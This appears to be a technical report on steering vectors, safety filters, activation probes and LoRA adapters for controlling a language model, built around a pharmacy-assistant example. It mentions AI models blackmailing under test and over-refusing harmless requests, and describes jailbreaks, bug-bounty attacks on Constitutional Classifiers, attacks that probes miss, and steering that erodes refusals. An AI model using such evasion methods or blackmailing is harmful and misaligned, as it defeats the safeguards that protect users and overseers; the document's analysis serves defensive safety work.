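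Steering one part of the model can also have both useful and harmful effects. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) took one 128-number component of Llama 2 7B and changed its numbers one at a time. On a set of yes-or-no questions, changing some numbers raised accuracy and changing others lowered it. Changing the best single number brought accuracy to 74.53%, compared with 73.70% for a leading method that changes whole components and 70.52% without steering. The 0.83-point lead over that method is small, and picking the best of about 32 numbers inflates it, but the drops in accuracy from changing some of the others support the idea that the component mixes useful and harmful effects.

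Another difficulty is that the direction that changes what a model says about a behaviour may differ from the one that changes the behaviour itself. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same steering to four open-weight models as they answered questionnaires about risk and as they performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed the models' answers were largely separate from those that changed their actions. A vector that makes the pharmacy's assistant agree that it must never state a dose might therefore not change its replies to parents.

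### Attempts to protect refusals

If overlap with the refusal direction causes the damage, removing the overlap should prevent it. With r as the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, Li and colleagues used

new v = v − (v·r)r

This shrank the average effect on harmful answers by about 15% to 25% in five of the models and by 11% in the smallest, which is surprisingly little given how well the overlap predicted the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, not just r, or that later layers rebuild the removed part.

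Xiong and colleagues changed the examples instead. They built a new compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions paired with helpful answers and 50 harmful ones paired with refusals, so that the contrast no longer favoured answering everything. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, the only model they report for this remedy:

| | Unsteered | Original vector | Vector with refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|
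| Harmful requests answered | 4% | 36% | 5% |
| Same, under an automated attack | 73% | 93% | 76% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 0% | 1% |

The new vector undid nearly all the harm, but its remaining benefit over no steering was a single request out of the 100 in the harmless test. A model that refuses harmless questions more often, such as Gemma 7B, would be a better test of whether the vector can stay useful while protecting refusals.

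Gates and caps might also help, because they leave some activations unchanged. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how well their gated vectors produced a trait and kept the text coherent, which doesn't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating any vector as a patch to the model and repeating safety tests, including automated attacks, whenever someone changes the vector, the layers or the strength. For the pharmacy, this means testing refusals even if it steers only for politeness.

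### Steering outside the laboratory

There is little public evidence of steering in products that people rely on. Anthropic offers capping as a research demonstration, in which visitors can chat with a capped and an uncapped open-weight model. Lu and colleagues list putting capping into production as an open challenge, along with alternatives such as steering during training.

Tools for building such systems do exist. IBM has released an open-source toolkit for running and comparing steering methods, described in *AI Steerability 360* (2026). Guide Labs has designed a model, Steerling-8B, around steering. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that users can add or suppress concepts while the model runs, though this is the company's account of its own model.

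ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* describes a hosted system from the financial technology company Ramp as "production-ready". Ramp's engineers had to calibrate the steering strength and choose which attention layers to steer, and they cut the start-up time from 60–120 seconds to 5–12 seconds. But the system is an experimental platform for exploring models, so it gives no data on how often steering fails for ordinary customers. Large providers could be steering the models they host without announcing it, and customers who receive only text couldn't reliably tell.

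## Filters and probes around the model

Filters and probes check the text a model writes, whereas decoding and steering methods change it. A filter or probe can therefore block a reply that breaks a rule and leave all other replies unchanged. A filter that reads only text also works with any hosted model.

### What each kind of check reads

An input filter checks the customer's request before the model starts writing. It can save the computation needed to generate a reply, but it has to predict what the reply would contain. The model might answer "How much can my daughter have?" with a dose or with a polite referral. An output filter checks the reply, but without the request it can miss "Yes, twice that is fine", which gives a dose only if the parent has just typed "5 ml". An exchange classifier checks the request and the reply together. A probe also uses both, but through the activations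 the model computed while processing them, so it needs no second language model.

Most chat products show a reply as the model writes it, so a filter that waits for the full reply acts after the user has already seen the text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open-weight filter that estimates the probability of harm at every token. It triggers when the probability reaches 0.975 on one token or 0.70 on two in a row. The higher threshold catches very short harmful replies, and the lower one catches gradual drift without reacting to a single doubtful token. On one H100 GPU handling 64 replies at once, the filter takes 0.37 milliseconds per token, or about 75 milliseconds for a 200-token reply. AlignBeam made answers about five times slower.

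A classifier that receives both the prompt and the reply may rely on only one of them. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their classifier on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so it could do well by judging the prompt. Further training on 106,043 replies, including many that turned harmful partway through, raised its average F1, a score that combines missed harm and false alarms, from 72.8 to 83.6. The pharmacy's training examples should therefore include many exchanges in which a parent asks for a dose and gets a referral, or the filter may learn to block the question regardless of the reply.

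### What happens when a check fires

The software can stop the reply and show a fixed message, replace the remainder with a safe completion, or let the reply finish and send it to a person for review. It can also combine add-ons. For example, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a system that can steer the model towards a safe response after a probe raises a flag. *Undercurrent* (2026), a tool for running probes on live models, separates inline probes, which can abort a reply, from asynchronous ones, which run alongside it. An asynchronous probe would enforce the dosage rule poorly, because the parent may read the dose before anyone acts on the alert.

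Anthropic often passes a flagged request to a weaker model. When a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 answers instead, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026). This can lower the quality of the answer without an obvious refusal. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate on one agent test of 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for those diverted to an older model, Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap is only a rough estimate of the loss in quality.

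Customers also need to know when a filter has acted. Anthropic at first hid one of Fable 5's safeguards, which covered the development of advanced language models. After criticism, it told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible.

### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most harmful questions in a field. Anthropic's main concern was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers built the filters in five steps:

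1. Write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language.
2. Have a model without refusal training write requests and replies of both kinds.
3. Vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks.
4. Fine-tune one language model to classify requests and another to predict, at every token, whether the whole reply will be harmful.
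5. Choose the thresholds that catch the most attacks while keeping false alarms on harmless conversations below a set limit.

Researchers can cover a new danger by editing the constitution, generating new examples and retraining only the filters. The permitted categories, such as listing common medications, are essential for limiting false alarms.

The prototype was robust, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable. In a programme with rewards of up to $15,000, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none got answers to all ten target questions with one strategy. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the output filter fired.

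The next system used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The filters increased computation by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, but this increase was not statistically significant.

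Anthropic then let the public attack the system for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, in more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case of one. Participants got feedback from an automatic grader, which a real attacker would lack, and Anthropic did not repair the filters during the test. Even so, the 4.4% average was little help in predicting whether a persistent person could get through.

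### The version of January 2026

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the first design could miss harm that was clear only when the request and reply were read together. They replaced its two filters with an exchange classifier. The change more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it. They later replaced the cheaper one with a probe.

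The probe is a weighted sum of the activations at each token:

score = w·h + b

Here h contains the activations from every layer, and w and b are learned during training. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. Because one odd token can produce a high score, they average the scores over 16 tokens during training and use a running average when the probe is in use.

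In the final system, the probe screens everything. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the decision depends on both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The two tend to make different mistakes, which is why combining them worked better than combining two separate classifiers.

| Design | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Live traffic refused |
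|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% more compute. That fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%.

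Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness. Using a strategy that took 30 hours to find, they got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. No strategy produced answers to all eight at that level of detail.

One weakness in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate in the table, but a single event is weak evidence. By the rule for one failure, the 95% upper bound is 4.7/198,000, or 0.024 per thousand, which is higher than the 0.019 per thousand found for the first design. If the new system were only as robust as the first, testers would still have found at most one weakness about 12% of the time. This calculation is rough because testers learn from their attempts, but the fall in cost is much better established than the gain in robustness. Reward programmes can also miss weaknesses.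 Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks on the older filters cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between these results suggests that other attacks might reduce accuracy less.

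### What a two-stage cascade costs

Let c1 be the cost of running the first check on an exchange, c2 the cost of the second, and f the share of exchanges that the first passes on. The average cost is

c1 + f × c2

In the third design, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. With c2 = 1, the average compute is 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433, less than half of what running the second classifier on everything would use. The first stage accounts for 77% of the total, so reducing its compute was the best way to save more.

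The probe used almost no compute and passed 5.5% of traffic to the next stage. Average compute therefore becomes 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, which is 7.9 times lower than 0.433 and agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

A cascade saves more compute when suspicious exchanges are rarer. It uses less than the second check alone only if f, the fraction of exchanges sent to the second check, is below 1 − c1/c2. That limit is two thirds when the first check uses a third as much compute as the second. Few people ask Claude about chemical weapons, but many of the pharmacy's customers will mention medicines. If the first check sent half of the pharmacy's exchanges to the second, a cascade of two classifiers would save only 17%.

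A cascade can also miss more harmful exchanges, because the second check runs only on what the first one flags. If the first catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, together they catch 93%. Lowering the first threshold reduces this loss but raises f. It doesn't necessarily cause many more refusals, because the second check must also flag an exchange before it is refused.

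### How probes fail on unfamiliar inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes meant to detect when users ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. It compared these with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as the filter. The first two rows below show false alarms and the rest show missed attacks.

| Type of request | Gemini 2.5 Flash as filter | Simple probe | Improved probe |
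|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | 0.3% | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about security | 14.09% | 11.41% | 6.71% |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Attacks inside very long texts | 6.06% | 99.13% | 3.03% |
| Attacks disguised by known methods | 8.74% | 70.48% | 2.41% |
| Attacks newly rewritten by another model | 20.65% | 47.56% | 42.46% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole request, so it misses nearly every attack in a long text. If ten consecutive tokens score 8 and 100,000 others score −1, the average is still about −1. The improved probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result, which here would be 8. Taking maximums can cause false alarms, because a long harmless text has many chances to produce a high score. One design that added up the highest single-token scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of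 long ordinary requests.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than checks on text. These results support this claim for disguises the attackers had already published, but not for newly rewritten attacks, where the improved probe missed twice as many as Gemini did. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt. They got better results by using the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sending the rest to Gemini. This cascade made fewer errors than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Google has since used the findings to put probes into its live Gemini service.

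A probe is also more closely tied to its model than a text filter is, because engineers have to train the probe on that model's activations and check it again if they fine-tune the model.

### False alarms per million requests

A false-alarm rate of 0.05% means 500 wrongly refused requests per million, whereas 0.38% means 3,800. The pharmacy handles about 50,000 requests a month, so the lower rate would mean about 25 wrong refusals a month.

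The paper defines the 0.05% rate as the share of all queries refused, though Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so wrong refusals number at most 500 per million queries. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop from the original system, using the earlier figure of 0.38%. In the live-traffic comparison above, the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

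When harmful requests are rare, most alarms are false even at these rates. If ten requests in a million are harmful and the filter catches all ten but also flags 500 harmless ones, only about 2% of its alarms are correct. A company should therefore be slow to accuse a customer or close an account because of one alarm.

Open guard models appear to do much worse. The smaller version of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight input filter modelled on Anthropic's method, has 0.8 billion parameters. Averaged over seven benchmarks, it wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones, but its average F1 was still higher than that of open guards with up to 27 billion parameters. A 4.3% false-alarm rate would mean 43,000 wrong refusals per million harmless requests, 86 times Anthropic's figure.

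Most of that difference could come from the tests. Safety benchmarks contain many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while most requests in live traffic are obviously harmless. The open guard Llama Guard 3 had an average false-alarm rate of about 0.06% on five plainly harmless datasets, including school mathematics and programming exercises, according to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026). That is 600 per million, close to Anthropic's figure. Anthropic's filters also cover a much narrower range of harms than a general guard. The pharmacy would have to run the candidates on its own customers' questions to find out which is better.

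A low false-alarm rate can also mean that a filter isn't working. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), two text-only guards blocked none of the 200 harmless and 100 harmful inputs sent through a channel they could not read.

Providers choose how many false alarms to accept. Anthropic deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). After Amazon researchers found a way around them in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier in under three weeks. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more routine coding requests. In biology, the company first blocked almost everything. In August, it rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut diversions to the weaker model by about 85%. Both changes took weeks, and neither required retraining Fable 5.

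### What a filter cannot do

A filter can withhold a bad answer, but it cannot improve the model's ability to answer or reduce its refusals. If the pharmacy's assistant gives wrong advice about storing insulin, a good filter could block the reply, but the customer would still have no correct advice. If the model itself refuses too often, removing the filter won't make it answer.

A filter also covers only the harms that its training examples represent. Anthropic's weapons classifiers would correctly allow a child's dose of fever medicine, because their constitution permits ordinary medical information. Anthropic lists fraud without malware, cheating in games and web scraping as outside the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, though separate classifiers block some of these. The pharmacy would need its own constitution that forbids doses in any form but permits other numbers, such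 as prices and opening hours.

Finally, whoever runs the model can leave the filter out. Anthropic did this deliberately with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and initially restricted it to selected partners. Only the provider can make that choice for a hosted model, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter or probe, so neither protects against misuse by that person. The pharmacy's filter is no weaker if its assistant uses an open-weight model, because customers can reach the assistant only through the pharmacy's servers.

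## Adapters, and combining add-ons or moving them to another model

Unlike a filter, an adapter can change the answer itself, because its trained weights help to compute every token. For each weight matrix that it modifies, LoRA uses

W' = W + (α/r) × BA

W is the frozen matrix, and training changes only the small matrices A and B. A has r rows and B has r columns, where r is the rank. α is a fixed scaling factor.

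Suppose W turns a list of 4,096 numbers into another list of 4,096. It then has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A is 16 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 16, which gives

16 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 trained numbers

or 0.78% of the original matrix. The saving comes at the price of flexibility. A reduces the 4,096 numbers for each token to 16, and B uses those 16 as the strengths of 16 fixed directions. The adapter can move the output only along those directions. Training starts with B at zero, so a new adapter has no effect at all.

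A whole model contains many such matrices. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives counts of the trained numbers in adapters for Llama 3.1 8B. Scaled down to rank 16, the count for an adapter on every layer is about 44 million, or about half a per cent of the model.

### Serving many adapters from one model

At two bytes per number, Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes and each of these adapters about 88 megabytes. A hundred adapters would add less than 9 gigabytes, so the model and all the adapters would fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU. A company that runs assistants for a hundred pharmacies could give each pharmacy its own adapter.

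The server can also answer customers of different pharmacies at the same time. For a request with activations x that needs adapter number i, it computes

output = Wx + (α/r) × B_i(A_i x)

The first term uses the same W for every request, so the software computes it for the whole batch in one operation. It then adds the small second term separately for each adapter. Thinking Machines name vLLM and SGLang as widely available software that does this. This method works only if the adapters stay separate, because merging one into W would change the model for every pharmacy on the server.

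An adapter changes the model's activations, so a server generally can't reuse a prompt it cached under one adapter for a request that needs another. If a conversation switches adapters partway through, the server has to process the earlier messages again.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, training Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on the Tülu 3 instruction data and a set of reasoning examples. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did and ended with about the same loss, a measure of how improbable the example texts are under the model. Two models with equal loss could still differ in how often they break a rule, so the pharmacy could not make its choice from this result alone.

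LoRA fell behind when the dataset was too large for the adapter's rank. Learning then slowed but did not stop. LoRA also did worse with large batches (many examples per update), and raising the rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches, so an engineer can usually avoid this problem.

The choice of layers mattered more than the number of trained weights. Attention matrices move information between tokens, and feed-forward matrices process each token separately. An adapter with 0.25 billion trained weights in the attention matrices did worse than one with 0.24 billion in the feed-forward matrices. Hu and colleagues originally recommended adapting only attention, so some early comparisons probably made LoRA look weaker than it is. Another easy mistake is to reuse the learning rate (the size of each training step) from full fine-tuning, since the best rate for LoRA was about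 ten times higher.

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines' explanation is that an attempt marked only right or wrong provides at most one bit of information. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provides at most 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters to store them. A written example contains far more information than a right-or-wrong mark, so a large set of them can exceed an adapter's capacity.

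mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated the experiments on Qwen3 4B and again found equal performance when data were scarce, as well as the tenfold difference in learning rate. Its supervised runs used the first 6,400 examples of a dataset, so they support the claim about small datasets and don't test where the limit lies.

LoRA saves less computation than its small number of trained weights suggests. Hugging Face's reproduction guide, *LoRA Without Regret*, puts LoRA at about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning. Each training step has three parts that take roughly equal compute: running the model forward, working out how the activations should change, and doing the same for the weights. LoRA still needs the first two in full but avoids nearly all of the third. It reduces memory use much more, because training stores extra numbers for each trained weight and LoRA trains far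 fewer weights.

A few thousand example conversations about medicines are well within the range where LoRA should match full fine-tuning. Like full fine-tuning, a LoRA adapter can weaken the model's refusals.

### GPT-6 Astra's weight edit, and steering by another name

Multiplying out the LoRA formula gives W'x = Wx + (α/r)BAx. The adapter therefore adds a vector to the activations, as steering does, but this vector depends on x. At rank 1, B is a single direction and A determines how far to push along it for each token. That is close to the gated steering vector of Heyman and Vandeputte. People argued publicly about this overlap in November 2026.

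Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, 2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, better at mathematics without gradients or a training loop. Qwen often repeats the same lines of reasoning until it runs out of tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, which raised Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers described this as a language model natively reading and writing another network's weights.

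Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the edit from Astra's published logs:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it.
2. It ran all eight through Qwen and subtracted the average activation on the productive texts from the average on the looping ones. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the loop direction, u.
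3. It looked at the matrices that end the feed-forward part of layers 15 and 19. Each column of such a matrix is a vector that the layer adds to the activations, multiplied by the activity of one neuron.
4. It chose the 64 columns in each layer that pushed hardest along u on looping text, and subtracted six times each column's component along u.

Suppose a column adds 0.2 along u for each unit of its neuron's activity. After the edit, it adds 0.2 − 6 × 0.2 = −1.0 per unit. The edit has no effect when the neuron is inactive. When the neuron's activity is 3, the column's contribution along u changes from 0.6, which pushes the model towards looping, to −3, which pushes it away.

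Every column changes by a multiple of the same u. With v as the list of those multiples and h as the neurons' activity, the edited layer computes

W'h = Wh + (v·h)u

This is steering along a fixed direction with a strength that depends on the text, and it is exactly a rank-1 adapter, with u as B and v as A. The edit changed 131,072 weights (2 × 64 × 1,024), coincidentally the same number as in the rank-16 adapter above, but u and the multiples together are only 1,152 numbers.

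Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) drew the same conclusion in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*. They argued that Astra had behaved like a clever researcher applying known steering techniques. The prompt had already mentioned looping as a possible problem. They improved on the edit by training v, which they call a sensing vector, while keeping Astra's direction. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real reasoning did.

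Astra spent about eight hours choosing v by trial and error. Barry replaced that search with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. It looks for the v with the smallest total size that pushes looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount and barely moves productive ones. His solver takes about a minute per run. These are his scores on problems he didn't use for fitting or tuning:

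| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | MATH-500 | School mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, direction from Qwen's own reasoning | 16,271 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 |

The last row needed no language model to write examples, and it lost only about four points on each mathematics test.

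*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) found an even closer link with ordinary steering vectors. Syed trained only the weights with the largest gradients, between 140 and 139,750 of them, on correct answers that Qwen had written itself. Two to nine minutes of training on one GPU raised MATH-500 accuracy from 15.4% to 39.0–45.5%, with answers limited to 4,096 tokens. Fifty examples were enough. The largest changes were to weights attached to one channel in each of the first three layers. These channels' activity hardly varies from token to token, so changing their weights adds nearly the same vector at every token. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model worked as well as an edit confined to those channels.

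Qwen probably learned very little mathematics from Astra's edits. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44–52% with its long reasoning mode off, as it is by default. The edits removed a fault that was hiding an existing ability, and switching off long reasoning, which any user can do, had much the same effect. On Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, the edits raised the mathematics score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

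Not every adapter is equivalent to a single steering direction. A rank-16 adapter on a hundred matrices has 1,600 directions, and the later ones act on activations that the earlier ones have already changed. But a small weight edit should get the same safety tests as a steering vector, even if it is saved in what looks like an ordinary model file.

Engineers can also carry the subtraction behind steering vectors over to weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* trains two small fine-tunes, one towards a behaviour and one towards its opposite, and subtracts the second set of weight changes from the first:

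new weights = original weights + strength × (changes towards − changes against)

Anything the two fine-tunes share, such as the length of the examples, should largely cancel out. For the pharmacy, one fine-tune would learn to withhold doses and the other to state them. The method reduced sycophancy and often generalized to new situations better than activation steering did. DExperts similarly compares two models' logits, but it has to run both models for every token.

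### Asking for two properties in one prompt

The pharmacy wants its assistant to be polite and clear, and to say nothing about doses. Plug-and-play control is appealing because engineers could build a separate part for each requirement and attach all three.

Prompts are the easiest add-ons to combine, because combining two instructions only means writing both. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* with three models of 11 to 14 billion weights. They asked each model for texts with a property, such as humour, at five levels from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 then compared the five texts in pairs and ranked them. The score is the rank correlation between the intended and judged orders, where 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no relationship, and swapping two neighbouring texts gives 0.9. They then repeated the test while also asking for a fixed level of a second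 property.

These are averages over the six properties and three writing tasks:

| Model | One property requested | Second property also requested |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.91 | 0.83 |

In one pair, clarity and politeness, adding a requested level of politeness cut Gemma's control of clarity in stories from 0.92 to 0.35, while its control of politeness fell only from 0.98 to 0.86. The weaker property can thus lose much more control than the stronger one, and a team that checks only politeness would miss the drop in clarity control.

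The pharmacy's task is easier because it wants high levels of both properties, whereas Labroo and colleagues also asked for combinations such as very clear and not at all polite. Larger models may well do better too. Still, the study shows that a prompt can stop controlling one property when someone adds a harmless request for another.

### Adding adapters together

Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*, trained separate adapters and combined them with no further training. They used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen model at lower precision to save memory. The main method sums the adapters' outputs:

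output = Wx + (α/r)B₁A₁x + (α/r)B₂A₂x + …

Three of the adapters controlled sentiment, each trained on a different collection of reviews. Summed together, they beat the adapter specialised for each test in seven of nine cases, by about two percentage points on average. But all three had the same function, and summing them pushes the model three times as hard as averaging them. Averaging scored lower on all three host models, so some of the gain may come from a stronger push in one direction.

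Two topic adapters, one trained on news summaries and the other on encyclopedia entries, gave the opposite result. On every host model, their sum scored about four to five points lower on overall topic control than the news adapter alone.

In the test most relevant to the pharmacy, each text had to have both a given sentiment and a given topic. A text counted as a success only if classifiers detected both.

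| Adapters attached | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 20.0% | 20.4% |
| Sentiment only | 25.7% | 26.4% | 21.5% |
| Topic only | 22.6% | 24.0% | 26.1% |
| Both, outputs summed | 23.9% | 26.8% | 25.5% |
| Five separately trained adapters, summed | 24.1% | 20.8% | 22.8% |

Attaching both adapters improved on the unmodified models, but it beat the better single adapter on only one of the three models, Llama 3.1, by 0.3 points before rounding. Each adapter also interfered with the other's effect. On one set of short prompts, the Llama 3.1 sentiment adapter produced the right sentiment 89.5% of the time alone and 75.6% with the topic adapter attached. Topic control fell from 66.5% to 58.2%.

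Lorandi and Belz suggest that the topic adapters' signal may be too weak and that giving some adapters more weight could help. Another likely cause is that each adapter learned from texts labelled for only one property.

They also report that summing outputs works better than averaging the adapters' weights, but that comparison is hard to trust. On two of the sentiment tests, the average of the sentiment and topic adapters scored the same, to two decimal places, as the topic adapter alone on all three models. The sentiment adapter seems to have had little effect on the averaged version.

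An engineer who needs two behaviours would probably do better to train one adapter on conversations that show both than to combine two adapters. But the engineer could then no longer remove one behaviour and keep the other, which was much of the reason for having separate adapters.

### Adding vectors, edits and filters

Hewitt found that adding two working steering vectors can steer a model for an unrelated task, and one vector can steer for four tasks at four strengths. A possible explanation for both results is that the layers after the steered one don't respond in proportion to their input. For example, a neuron might stay inactive until its input passes 3. Two vectors that each raise the input by 2 would leave it inactive when used alone, but together they would bring the input to 4 and activate it. The neuron's output could then push the reply towards a third task and suppress the first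 two. Doubling one of the vectors would also activate the neuron.

Hewitt acknowledges that adding vectors often works well and that some directions may really be linear. Other studies he cites found that steering robustly for several concepts at once is difficult, but they also offer techniques that help. Engineers still can't assume that two vectors are safe to combine just because each passed its tests separately.

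Some edits work better together. Syed applied Astra's edit to Qwen together with a half-strength version of the gradient-based one. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, Astra's edit alone scored 52.1% and the half-strength edit alone scored 46.7%. Together they scored 62.2% and used half as many tokens as Astra's edit. The two edits act on different layers, but both stop the same looping. The sentiment adapters that combined well also shared a single aim. Combining sentiment with topic, or clarity with politeness, is closer to what people usually mean by combining add-ons, and it gave much poorer results.

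Add-ons that act at different stages should be easier to combine. Suppose a prompt lets a dose through in one conversation in a hundred, and an output filter misses one dose in twenty. If the two fail independently, a dose reaches a parent in one conversation in 2,000. They may not, because the doses that get past the prompt could be the oddly worded ones that the filter also misses. If the filter misses half of the doses the prompt lets through, the rate is one in 200. Unlike a second steering vector, the filter cannot make the model write more doses.

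Testing every combination of add-ons quickly becomes impractical. Five add-ons give 31 combinations with at least one switched on, and 3,000 trials of each would take 93,000 conversations. It makes more sense to choose one combination, test it as a single system and repeat the test when any part changes.

### What survives a change of model

When a team replaces its model, which add-ons it can keep depends mainly on whether they work with text, tokens or the model's internal numbers.

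| Add-on | What carries over | What the team has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text | Run the tests again and perhaps reword it |
| Text filter | The whole filter | Check its thresholds on the new model's replies |
| Expert and anti-expert models | Both models, if the vocabularies match | Choose the strength again |
| Steering vector | The contrasting examples | Compute the vector again and choose a layer and strength |
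| Probe | The labelled conversations | Train it on the new activations |
| Adapter | The training conversations | Train it again |

A prompt will run on any model, but its effect can vary greatly between models. Using the same prompt templates, Labroo and colleagues measured an average control of 0.91 on Qwen and 0.69 on Llama when they requested one property. On clarity in argumentative texts, Qwen scored 0.65 and Llama −0.02, so the instruction had no useful effect on Llama. More seriously, the safety instruction that nearly eliminated blackmail by GPT-4.1 did nothing for DeepSeek Chat.

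Methods that change word probabilities usually need the two models to share a vocabulary. AlignBeam avoids this requirement by translating tokens through text, and other software does so by converting predictions to bytes.

Vectors, probes and adapters are tied to one model's weights. They may not fit a model of a different size, since Qwen3.5-0.8B uses 1,024 numbers per token and a larger model may use 4,096. Even two models of the same size can store the same information in different places. The pharmacy's example vector was (3, −2). If another model held those two quantities in the opposite order, the correct vector would be (−2, 3). The cosine similarity between the two vectors is −0.92, so the old vector would push the new model in nearly the opposite of the intended direction.

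The software may not give a warning when someone loads an adapter into a model it wasn't trained for. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have matrices of the same shape, so an adapter for one will load into the other without an error. It might work to some extent, because the two models are related, but only a test would show whether it still does what it did before. Lorandi and Belz trained a separate adapter for each host model, and they describe freely combining adapters, potentially across different hosts, as "currently far from realisable".

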